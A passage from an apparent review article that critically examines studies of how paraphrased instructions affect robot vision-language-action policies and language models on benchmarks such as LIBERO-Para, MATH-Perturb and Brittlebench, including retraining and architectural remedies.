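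The distance tracks difficulty when averaged over many sentences. Across the kinds of paraphrase in LIBERO-Para, its correlation with success ranges from −0.67 to −0.88, depending on the policy. Distance is less useful for predicting the effect of a single sentence. Li and colleagues found that paraphrases with embeddings closer to the training instruction reduced OpenVLA's success less (rank correlation 0.47), but found no such relation for π0.5 (−0.02). They had only about eight trials per paraphrase, and π0.5's success fell so little on most suites that there was little to predict.

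PRIDE also assumes that the two sentences describe the same task. Keyword similarity looks for matches to the original words and ignores any added ones. "Carefully turn on the stove" therefore has a keyword distance of 0 and a structural distance of one edit in nine nodes, which gives a PD of 0.06. "Never turn on the stove" would get the same PD, although it forbids the original task. If it entered the benchmark by mistake, PRIDE would reward a robot for turning on the stove. Mislabelled paraphrases with larger distances would do more harm, because they carry more weight. A tester has to confirm that the task is the same before calculating the score.

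### Comparing failed paths with successful ones

A robot may fail because it attempts the wrong task or because it attempts the right one clumsily. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by comparing the path of the gripper in each failed trial with the paths in successful trials. They used *dynamic time warping*, a measure of the distance between two paths that allows for differences in speed. It matches the points on one path to points on the other, in order, and chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. For each policy and task, the method has four steps:

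1. Reduce the gripper's path in every successful trial to 50 positions and average them to get a reference path.
2. Cut off any part of a trial that lasts longer than the longest success, and measure the distance from each trial's path to the reference.
3. Set the threshold at the largest distance found in any successful trial.
4. Label a failure as an execution error if its distance is within the threshold, and as a planning error if it is beyond it.

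The share of failures beyond the threshold ranged from 79.5% for the frozen version of π0.5 to 95.5% for OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal. Kim and colleagues conclude that paraphrases mostly disrupt task identification.

They repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds and classified even more failures as far. This is a weak test of the conclusion, since a stricter threshold can only move failures from the near group to the far group. A better argument for the conclusion is that the original threshold was already generous about what counted as near. Near failures were also rare, at 1.6% to 5.2% of all trials for six of the seven configurations. Those policies fail in 1.2% to 3.9% of trials even with the training instruction, so many of the near failures may not be caused by paraphrasing.

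The frozen version of π0.5 had near failures in 12.5% of trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that it sometimes identified the task correctly but lacked the skill to finish it. It also failed in 21.4% of trials with the training instruction, which again suggests poor execution more than an effect of the paraphrases.

### Why a distant path does not prove the wrong task

The path test shows that most robots that failed the task moved unusually, but it does not record which object they approached. A robot told to "put the container on the cooktop" might do the wrong task by putting the bowl on the plate. Or it might reach for the bowl, miss it and wander off, or stay near its starting position. All three paths could be far from the reference. The test uses only the gripper's position, so it also doesn't record whether the gripper closed on anything.

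Trial length adds to the problem. The simulation stops as soon as a robot succeeds, while a failing robot keeps moving until time runs out. Cutting every trial to the length of the longest success removes only some of this extra movement. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to predict OpenVLA-OFT's failures from how much its proposed movements changed after small changes to the camera image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, their method scored 0.96 over whole trials but only 0.44 over the first five decisions, which every trial included, so the high score came from the length of the trials.

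Evidence from inside the policies also weakens the inference that a robot far from the reference path is doing the wrong task. In the experiment described earlier from *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the movements that π0.5 proposed for a paraphrase were closest to those for the correct training instruction in 94.1% of cases. The figures were 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. π0.5 failed in 26.4% of LIBERO-Para trials in the same study. If the 94.1% and 26.4% figures describe a similar mix of paraphrases, more than three-quarters of the failures came from cases where the proposed movements still resembled the correct task, even if every mismatch led to a failure. Kim and colleagues classed 91.6% of π0.5's failures as planning errors. Their result is based on the whole path and the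 earlier one on a short sequence of proposed movements, but they can both hold only if many robots strayed from the reference path without simply switching to another task.

The same paper reports two interventions on VLA-Adapter that help to locate the fault. In one, the researchers ran a paraphrase but replaced the language model's output, just before the last block of the movement network, with the output for the training instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%, which shows that differences in this one signal caused most of the failures. The paper also takes the result as proof that the correct task information had survived the paraphrase, but the result does not show this because the replacement itself contained that information.

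The other intervention is better evidence that the information survived. The researchers used eight tasks to find 32 directions in the network's activity that separated training instructions from paraphrases, then removed those directions while the policy performed the two remaining tasks. Removing them could not add information about which task to do, yet success rose from 55% to 90% in 20 trials. Removing random directions did not bring the movements any closer to the normal ones. At least for VLA-Adapter, a paraphrase seems to add a disturbance to a signal that still identifies the task.

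A tester can check more directly whether the policy attempted the wrong task. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so software could run all ten success checks on every failed trial and record any other task the robot completed. For incomplete attempts, the tester could compare the path with the reference paths for all ten tasks instead of only the correct one, and record the first object the robot touched. A path close to the reference for another task would support the claim that the policy chose that task, while a path far from all ten would suggest a different kind of failure.

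### The policies and settings tested

These performance losses were measured mainly in openly available policies fine-tuned on ten to forty sentences and tested in simulation. Li and colleagues note that the training instruction may have less effect on a policy trained on more varied language. In both LIBERO studies, language models wrote the paraphrases in English. Requests written by people might contain more unusual object names, leave out more information or use more ordinary phrasing, so the losses in real use could be larger or smaller.

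Results outside LIBERO are harder to interpret. In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues found that paraphrases lowered π0.5's success by about 19 points on one-arm tasks and 24 points on two-arm tasks. These averages leave out tasks where the policy succeeded less than 10% of the time with the original instruction. Across all tasks, it succeeded in only 21.2% of unaltered one-arm trials and 12.6% of unaltered two-arm trials, so it had not learned many of the tasks well. The results suggest that the problem is not limited to LIBERO, but the size of these drops cannot be compared with drops from policies that start above 95%.

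Morgan and colleagues also tested five of their tasks on a physical robot. The effects of the disturbances in simulation and on the robot differed by an average of 12.3 points, after adjusting for success without disturbances. They used only ACT, the policy that seems to ignore its instructions, and the physical tests included a missing instruction but no paraphrases. The results are therefore some evidence that simulation can predict the effect of a different table colour or a larger object, but not how much a paraphrase lowers success.

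## Retraining as a test of the cause

The policies in the LIBERO studies learned each task with a single sentence. If this is why they fail on paraphrases, further training with more sentences for the same tasks should remove the failures, even if the demonstrations stay the same. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on OpenVLA, whose success on the Spatial suite fell by 38.0 points with paraphrases.

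### Changing only the wording

The researchers continued training the published Spatial version of OpenVLA on the same 432 demonstrations. Each time the training program drew a recorded moment, it replaced the instruction with one of 21 paraphrases for that task, 210 across the ten tasks. The paraphrases were natural rewordings, synonym replacements and structural rewrites. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The 2,000 training steps took about an hour.

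Extra training might make a policy more robust whatever sentences the training uses. Li and colleagues therefore trained a control with the same demonstrations, settings and number of steps, but with the ten original sentences. The table shows the drop in each policy's performance, in percentage points, when paraphrases replaced the training instruction. A negative drop means that the policy did better with paraphrases.

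| Version of OpenVLA | Training instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Cost | Withheld paraphrases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.6% | 47.6% | 38.0 | 57.6% | 28.0 |
| Retrained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | −2.0 | 83.6% | −2.0 |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 32.0 | 56.4% | 26.4 |

Most of the control's performance drop on paraphrases remained, so the new wording caused the retrained policy's improvement. Results on the withheld paraphrases show that the policy did more than memorise 210 new sentences, since these paraphrases were conversational requests, a style that the training pool did not contain. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the retrained policy lost 2.0 points on paraphrases and the control lost 36.8.

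Typing errors were also absent from the training pool, and the performance drop they caused shrank from 28.8 points to 6.8. Structural rewrites had caused the largest drop, which shrank from 48.0 points to 2.4.

The same retraining method worked on the Goal suite. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36.8 points before retraining and by 4.0 points after, compared with 43.6 points for the control. For OpenVLA-OFT, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to zero, while the control's was 10.0. The zero slightly overstates the improvement, because retraining also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with the training instruction from 100% to 96.8%. The control's success with that instruction fell to 97.2%, so the further training probably caused this loss, regardless of which sentences were used.

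Narrow training wording therefore explains nearly all of OpenVLA's performance loss on these paraphrases. But the paraphrases kept every object name, so the experiment does not show whether retraining would teach a policy that "range" can mean "stove".

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* provides some evidence on harder rewordings. The researchers trained π0 and π0.5 on paraphrases from one language model and tested them on Goal instructions rewritten by another. π0's average success over five kinds of rewording rose from 45.1% to 66.8%. For instructions that replaced object names with descriptions, it reached only 28.0%, up from 7.4%. One of these instructions called a wine bottle a sealed container for pouring "grape-based drinks", so a low score does not mean that π0 would fail with an ordinary synonym.

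π0.5's average stayed at 75.6%, perhaps because its earlier training had already made it fairly robust. Paraphrase training did help it with instructions rewritten by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, on which its success was 69.4%, compared with 63.3% without the training.

### The risk of teaching indifference

Paraphrase training teaches a policy to make the same movements in response to different wordings of an instruction. Taken too far, it could teach the policy to ignore differences that change the task, such as the one between "top drawer" and "middle drawer". Such a policy would be over-stable in Niu and Bansal's sense, but it would score high on a paraphrase test.

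The risk depends on the training data. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy must distinguish their instructions to reproduce the demonstrations. In Spatial, a policy can identify most tasks from the layout, so training with varied wording might push it towards relying on the layout.

The retrained policy still used its instructions. Li and colleagues checked this with the wrong-instruction probe, which gives the policy another task's instruction but scores the original task. On Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 2.4% of these trials before retraining and 2.8% afterwards. On Goal, it succeeded in none before or after.

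However, the probe only swaps instructions between tasks the policy already knows. It does not test a small change that creates an unfamiliar task, such as asking the policy to put the bowl beside the plate instead of on it.

The paraphrases that one of the authors had rejected as task changes provide an accidental test of smaller changes. On Spatial, the control lost 40.2 points on the rejected paraphrases and 25.9 on the accepted ones. The retrained policy lost only 1.9 points on the rejected paraphrases and gained 4.9 on the accepted ones. If the author's labels were right, the retrained policy kept doing the original task when the instruction asked for something else, but the author may have been too strict and rejected paraphrases that preserved the task. Li and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to real task changes "is not established either way".

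These trials are also weak because the rejected paraphrases came from the training pool, where each was paired with demonstrations of the original task. If the paraphrases did change the task, training had directly taught the policy to respond wrongly to those sentences, so the result does not show how it would respond to new ones.

The withheld paraphrases avoid this problem. The author judged that those used in 72 of the 250 trials changed the task, and the published figures imply that the retrained policy did about 3 points better in those trials than with the training instruction. It therefore treated even these unfamiliar sentences as requests for the original task. With so few trials and one annotator, this result only justifies further testing. A better test would make small, deliberate task changes, give each its own success check, and compare the policy before and after retraining.

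Mislabelled paraphrases distort test scores, but they may do more harm in training, because the robot learns from them to do something other than what the user asked.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* treats a possible sign of this problem as greater resilience. After paraphrase training, π0's success rate rose from 25.2% to 41.9% with a blank instruction and from 7.8% to 52.8% with the most heavily masked instructions.

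A blank instruction contains no request, so the first increase means that π0 more often did the usual task for the scene. It may have become better at handling strange input or more reliant on the scene. π0.5's success with a blank instruction fell from 50.1% to 46.2%, so paraphrase training does not always increase it.

### Training on new tasks

In LangGap, Hou and Zhao also retrained a policy, but they added new tasks instead of new wordings. They used a scripted controller to produce demonstrations of the new tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures of new and original tasks. The table gives success on the new tasks included in each mixture.

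| New tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Training on five new tasks helped, but training on sixteen made the policy worse at those sixteen. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 could do some of the sixteen before retraining because they resembled original tasks, and that it lost this ability when retrained without the original tasks. Including the original tasks brought the success rate back to barely above its starting point. In the mixture with five new tasks, the original tasks seem to have diluted the new data.

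Hou and Zhao interpret these results as a "fundamental limitation" of current VLAs. A problem with the training is at least as plausible, because the policy failed on tasks it had just been trained on. The sixteen tasks had about 150 demonstrations each, three times as many as LIBERO provides per task, and other policies learn ten LIBERO tasks well from fewer than 500 demonstrations in total. The scripted demonstrations or the training settings may have been unsuitable. A useful control would be to train with the same settings on scripted demonstrations of original tasks.

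These experiments concern a different fault from the one Li and colleagues addressed. A robot that has never moved a ramekin may need demonstrations of the movement, which more ways of saying "bowl" will not provide. More varied training sentences are what a robot needs if it can already move the bowl but fails when told to "retrieve" it. The low success rates in LangGap are therefore not evidence against paraphrase training.

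Training on more tasks doesn't make a policy better at handling paraphrases either. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites lost almost as much performance on paraphrases as the version trained only on the Goal suite.

The larger training set still had only one sentence for each task. A policy can learn forty such sentences without learning that two different sentences can mean the same thing. Li and colleagues provided that information by pairing several sentences with the same demonstrations. Kim and colleagues did not try this because computer-generated training sentences might have overlapped with their benchmark.

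### The architectural explanation

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that the "root cause is architectural" and that narrow wording is not the main problem. In its account, the language backbone, which processes the instruction, preserves a paraphrase's meaning, but the action module, which produces the movements, misuses it.

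In the probing experiment described earlier, the movements proposed for a paraphrase matched the correct task more often than chance in π0.5, VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, so some information about the task must have reached the movements. But SmolVLA's movements matched the wrong task almost half the time, so the experiment does not show that the paraphrase's meaning always reaches them.

To find the layer where the problem arises, the researchers replaced the signal for a paraphrase with the one for the training instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how much closer the proposed movements came to the normal ones. In VLA-Adapter, replacing the language signal at the last block of the action module removed 96.8% of the difference. Replacing the signal at any single layer removed at most 10.5% in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. No model met all three conditions the researchers had set for identifying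 one breaking point common to all architectures. The evidence that the fault lies in a particular place therefore comes mainly from VLA-Adapter.

VLA-Adapter's language backbone processes the instruction together with the current camera image, and the researchers suggest that this makes the language signal unstable. To test this, they gave the backbone the same dummy image throughout, while the action module still received real images by another route. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6% without any new training sentences. Joint processing seems to worsen the effect of paraphrases in this policy.

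The paper's remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), encodes the instruction separately from the images, using T5, a language model trained only on text. The policy's own backbone receives the fixed sentence "perform the task" instead, and a new action module learns to combine T5's output with the images and the robot's state. Training uses only the original instructions. For π0.5, the backbone still receives the real instruction, and T5's output supplements it.

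| Policy | Training instruction, before and after | LIBERO-Para, before and after | Cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2%, 98.0% | 46.8%, 70.9% | 51.4, 27.1 |
| SmolVLA | 72.0%, 78.0% | 4.5%, 49.1% | 67.5, 28.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.0%, 91.0% | 73.6%, 75.6% | 19.4, 15.4 |

The gains for VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA are large, and they show that architecture affects how much narrow wording hurts performance. But a loss of 15 to 29 points remained, and each result comes from a single training run.

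The evidence for π0.5 is much weaker. Half the reduction in its performance gap came from worse performance with the training instruction. After twice as much training, that performance recovered to 96.0%, but the gap was 20.2 points, slightly larger than without GSR. T5 also had little influence on this policy, which still succeeded in 74.0% of trials when T5 received the wrong instruction. The paper attributes π0.5's robustness to its large and varied pre-training, which is itself an explanation based on data.

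Another experiment in the paper suggests that the choice of language model matters as much as the separation. The researchers built ParaVLA, a small policy that processes text and images separately throughout. With T5, it succeeded in 92% of trials with the training instructions and 91% with ten handwritten paraphrases. When they replaced T5 with the language part of SmolVLM, the model on which SmolVLA is built, the rates were 85% and 41%. Separation alone therefore does not produce robustness. T5 had learned from a large amount of text before it received any robot instructions, so GSR may work partly by supplying the varied language that the robot data lack.

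The ten handwritten paraphrases were also easy, because most kept the object names. On LIBERO-Para, ParaVLA's success rate was 72.5%, well below its rate with the training instructions.

In a small test on a physical robot, GSR raised VLA-Adapter's success from 0% to 50% with the training instructions and from 0% to 40% with paraphrases. The original policy failed even with the training instructions, so the test mainly shows that GSR helped the policy tell the tasks apart, and it adds little about paraphrases.

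### Weighing the two explanations

The retraining experiment is the stronger evidence about OpenVLA. Li and colleagues kept the architecture and changed only the training sentences, and the performance drop on paraphrases disappeared. OpenVLA also processes images and text together, so joint processing does not make paraphrase failures unavoidable. The GSR paper objects that broadening the training language is very expensive, but Li and colleagues needed only about an hour of training, and generating and checking paraphrases for all 40 tasks cost $7.25.

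Architecture may still matter despite that success. GSR was tested on harder paraphrases, because LIBERO-Para replaces object names and includes hints and questions. The two studies also retrained different policies, so the performance losses that remained after retraining are not comparable.

The explanations are compatible. Training a policy on one sentence per task does not encourage it to ignore harmless differences in wording, even if its language backbone preserves the meaning. Training on paraphrases does encourage this, and T5 may also make those differences smaller in the input the policy receives.

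Jiang and colleagues found further signs that training matters, although they studied task changes. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, internal activity clustered mainly by the named object before fine-tuning and increasingly by the scene afterwards. Policies with a substantially different design, which also learn to predict future camera images, still targeted the old object when the instruction named a new one.

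No published experiment directly compares adding T5 with training on paraphrases. One could train VLA-Adapter with and without T5, and with and without paraphrases, then test all four versions on withheld sentences that include new object names. If paraphrases alone closed the gap, the case for a new architecture would be weak. If a large gap remained until T5 was added, varied wording would not be enough for that policy. Each version would also need a task-change test, because either remedy could raise paraphrase scores while making the robot less responsive to a different request.

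## The same separation in tests of language models

Tasks for a language model that answers questions or writes programs have the same three parts as a robot's tasks. The instruction is the question or request. The scene is the material that comes with it, such as a passage to read, a list of answer options or some starter code. The success check compares the reply with a reference answer or, if the reply is a program, runs it against tests.

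A paraphrase leaves the reference answer correct, while a task-changing edit usually makes it wrong by changing the quantity asked for, a condition or the kind of output. The table applies these edits to an invented problem.

| Edit | Wording | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | A shop sells 12 pens a day. How many does it sell in 5 days? | 60 |
| Paraphrase | If a shop's daily sales are 12 pens, how many pens does it sell in 5 days? | 60 |
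| Different quantity | A shop sells 12 pens a day. How many days does it take to sell 36? | 3 |
| Different condition | A shop sells 12 pens a day. How many does it sell in 5 days if it closes on one of them? | 48 |
| Different output | A shop sells 12 pens a day. Write a program that calculates its sales over 5 days. | A program that returns 60 |

Some task changes are easier to overlook. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tells its reviewers to mark down a supposed paraphrase if it asks for a list instead of one example, addresses a different audience, or asks why something is dangerous instead of how to do it.

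### One reversed word in a programming problem

In July 2025, Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested how models that write code respond to small edits. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and collected 11,853 Python programs from six models. Three were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering: o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers edited each problem up to ten times in a row, in one of three ways:

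- *Deletion* removes 10% of the words at each step.
- *Reversal* changes one word that should change the answer, such as "max" to "min".
- *Jargon* replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical term.

They ran every program on the original problem's tests, much as the wrong-instruction probe keeps a robot's original success check. A program that correctly solves a reversed problem should therefore fail. They also repeated the experiment with a neutral function name in the starter code, because a descriptive name can reveal the original problem. The table gives the share of programs that passed.

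| Edit | Function name kept | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Reversal | 46% | 34% |

With the function name in place, 46% of the programs for reversed problems still passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova describe the 54% that failed as having reacted to the change. As with the probe, though, a program could fail the old tests without solving the new problem. The models also failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit, so the reversals probably explain only 39 to 46 of the 54 percentage points.

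The figure also combines problems with one to ten edits, although the paper's summary presents it as the response to a single reversed word. The pass rate fell below 30% for most of the non-reasoning models by the tenth edit, so it was probably well above 46% after the first. Models may therefore have overlooked a single reversed word more often than the headline figure suggests. But some of these apparent oversights may not be errors, because the researchers acknowledge that the edits, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, may have left some problems compatible with the old tests.

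A function name that contradicts the text creates another difficulty. If the text asks for the smallest value but the function is called "findMax", a careful programmer might suspect a typo and ask. The models could not ask because they had to return code. Hiding the name lowered the pass rate on the old tests by 12 points, which suggests that the name had led the models to write some programs for the original task.

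The paper's summary describes the reasoning models as even less sensitive to reversals, but the 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant. They did pass the old tests 4.0 points more often after jargon edits, which is weak evidence of inattention because some of those edits hardly changed the task. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text and defines a segment as an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms, and all six models still counted the chunks between spaces. That was reasonable, because the number of chunks is the same whether they consist of characters or glyphs, and it is unclear what a "non-space phoneme" would be in written text.

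### Correct programs from mostly deleted problems

Ismailov and Asanova's other headline result is that models still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt missing. The deletion test included only the three non-reasoning models, and the 85% seems to be an average over all the deletion steps, including those that removed very little. The amount deleted is also uncertain, because according to the method section each step removes 10% of the *remaining* words, in which case ten steps would remove about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even so, when the function name was visible, every model's pass rate stayed at 80% or higher throughout, close to its rate on the complete problems.

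This does not show that the models are robust to new wording, because deletion only removes information, as it did in LIBERO-MOR's ambiguous instructions. A model can still reach the original solution by inferring the task from the surviving words and the starter code, or by recognising a problem from its training data and recalling the solution. LeetCode's problems are public, so the models had probably seen many of them.

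Hiding the function name lowered the pass rate by 20 points, from 85% to 65%. The remaining successes could reflect either inference or recall, because the code still listed the function's inputs and some of the text remained. A tester could separate the two by making the same deletions in unpublished problems of similar difficulty. If the models relied mainly on recall, their pass rate should fall much further on the new problems.

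Recall helps when a user wants the standard problem and has described it badly, but it is a problem when the user wants a variation. A model that correctly completes a fragment may also overlook the word that makes a new task different, so the deletion score should be paired with a task-change score. OpenVLA-OFT showed both behaviors in LIBERO's Object suite.

### Changes that keep or break the method

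Changing a number in a mathematics problem normally changes the answer, but the old method may still work. If the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10, changing 10 to 12 requires only two more additions. Changing 10 to a billion makes it impractical to add the numbers one by one, so a solver needs a formula. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates these two kinds of edit. Its "simple" edits allow the same reasoning as the original problem. Its "hard" edits require a different method, for example because they enlarge a key number, raise the degree of a polynomial or remove a symmetry that had made the problem easy.

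A simple edit is like asking a robot for another task it has learned, while a hard edit is like asking for a movement it was never trained to make. A model that repeats a memorised answer should fail both kinds of edit. One that has learned a single method should pass the simple edits but may fail the hard ones, even if it notices exactly what changed. A low score on hard edits alone therefore does not show that a model misread the question.

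In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases and both kinds of change on more recent models. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 436 calculation problems from atmospheric science textbooks. Models answer by writing a program, which a computer then runs.

| Edit | Items | Correct answer | Result |
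|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2,180 | Unchanged | No significant change in accuracy |
| New numbers | 1,730 | Recalculated | No significant change in accuracy |
| Trap that makes the usual method wrong | 67 | New answer by another method | Models failed 3% to 36% of traps based on problems they had solved |

The first two results cover 16 model configurations, from GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which solved 97.6% of the original problems, to Qwen 2.5 72B, which solved 41.1%. The test could have missed changes of less than about two points. To check for memorised answers, the researchers tested whether models that failed a problem with new numbers had given the answer to the original. They found 12 problems where at least two models had done so, too few to affect the overall result.

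For each trap, the researchers calculated in advance the wrong answer that the familiar method would give. A model that returns this answer has probably used that method, while a different wrong answer suggests another mistake. Recording which object a robot approaches serves the same purpose. In one trap, seven of the nine configurations tested returned the predicted wrong answer.

Ran and colleagues conclude that even frontier models remain weak when a condition invalidates a familiar method. The strongest configuration had a 3% failure rate, which does not fit that conclusion well. However, the design favoured strong models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and the researchers kept a trap only if a frontier model could solve it. The conclusion is better supported for the type of trap that pushes a standard approximation beyond its valid range. Across all configurations, models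 solved only 42% of these.

Formatting requirements are also conditions, and each needs its own check. Bibra, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek 971 prompts with varying numbers of formatting constraints (*Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*). Average compliance was only 0.46 to 0.56. They measured consistency under paraphrase separately, but they did so by comparing the words in the replies, so a model could score well by repeating the same wrong answer.

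### Synonyms in questions and answer options

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of paraphrase on 23 language models released by 2025. One kind replaces words with synonyms, and the other rearranges a sentence, for example by turning an active clause into a passive one. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, wrote both kinds for three tests: MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions; SQuAD, where a model finds an answer in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions.

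| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (overlap with the reference answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. However, their example from MMLU raises doubts about whether the synonyms preserve the meaning. The question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, but the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit".

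The rewriting model had instructions to preserve specialist terms, but here it did not. A good student could probably still find the right answer, but the question now also tests whether the student can decode invented names. In other questions, such a change could leave no clearly correct option. The researchers report no human check of how often this happened.

The results also suggest that the questions themselves caused part of the drop. The eleven models that originally scored above 75% on MMLU came from several developers, but all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, and their ranking barely changed. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had written the synonyms, lost 9.3 points. Faulty questions would hurt every capable model in this way, but so would a weakness that all the models share.

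Failures shared across models can help identify questions to check. *FormInv* (2026) applied this idea to MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, and flagged 4 of its 129 groups as containing a mislabelled paraphrase. In a separate trial, the method caught all eight errors that reversed the correct answer and missed one that left it unchanged. A person still has to inspect the flagged items, because every model may also fail a paraphrase that is fair but difficult.

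Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU (correlation 0.84), which they take as evidence that size does not bring robustness. Low starting scores are a simpler explanation for part of this correlation. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost only 0.9 points. Its score had little room to fall, like that of a robot policy with a small language share.

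### Judging a paraphrase by its answer

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats many kinds of edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. This rule resembles the equal-success-check standard for robots, and it suits tests whose only output is an answer.

The first half of the rule would be too weak alone. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 2 × 2?" have the same answer, but neither is a paraphrase of the other. The second half excludes versions that leave out information, but not versions that add help. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a problem about someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. A generated paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", which kept the final answer the same but removed the need to subtract. A model might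 do better on such a version without being any better at handling language.

Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits most likely to damage a question: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged that only five of 2,400 edited questions (0.2%) had lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller set, and their judgements matched GPT-5's in 94.0% of cases. If GPT-5 rejected as few questions in that set as it did overall, nearly every disagreement was a question that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted, so the experts rejected about 6%. Damage at that rate could explain much of Claude Opus 4.5's drop of 4.3 points with typing errors and 4.6 with deleted function words.

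The paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, were checked better. Three people rated a sample from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure the raters used the whole scale, a safeguard the LIBERO studies lacked.

The table, from the October 2026 version, gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and the drop in points under paraphrase. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

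| Model | Original questions | Cost of synonyms | Cost of new sentence structure | Cost of free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −2.7 | −1.8 | −3.2 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of these models. The paper's headline drop of about 21% came from a different edit, putting quotation marks around the prompt, on the smallest Llama model. GPT-5 is the exception in the table, but its loss may not be specific to paraphrasing, since it also lost 3.7 points when the researchers only added spaces around punctuation. They ran each version only once, so rerunning the original questions would help show how much of the loss was noise.

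Synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 0.8 points here, compared with 9.3 on MMLU in the test by Kostić and colleagues. The studies used different questions and different rewriting models. They also differed in what was rewritten, since Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing the question, while Kostić and colleagues also replaced terms in the answer options. Those terms work like the object names in a robot's instruction, so this gap resembles the one between the two measurements of OpenVLA-OFT, where new names for objects caused most of the drop in performance.

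Rewording the options can also raise scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) presents a method that judges each option by the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers paraphrased only the correct option, scores rose by 5 to 9 points. That option had more chances to receive a high probability, so a fair test has to treat all the options alike.

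A small average cost can hide many changes in individual answers. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), researchers therefore count answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues instead calculate how much of the variation in correctness occurs between versions of the same question. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly, then

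brittleness = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ].

The first quantity is zero if the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. Brittleness was around one half for most of the openly available models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures cover typing errors and formatting changes as well as paraphrases, and they are hard to compare between models of different ability. A model that answered nine in ten versions of every question correctly would have a brittleness of 100%, while one that always solved half the questions and never solved the other half would have a brittleness of 0%.

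### Right answers in the wrong format

A text-only model can understand a paraphrase, work out the right answer and still fail because the scoring program cannot read the reply. Many text tests require a single letter, a number in a box or data in a fixed format such as JSON, which software can read. LIBERO avoids this problem by checking the state of the simulated world.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied this failure in five small models. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests. When the original request called for only a label or choice, the models often answered its variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as falling outside the set of possible answers. The two shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for replies that chose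 a wrong label, so the 78% probably includes some ordinary errors. The figures also don't show that the prose answers were right.

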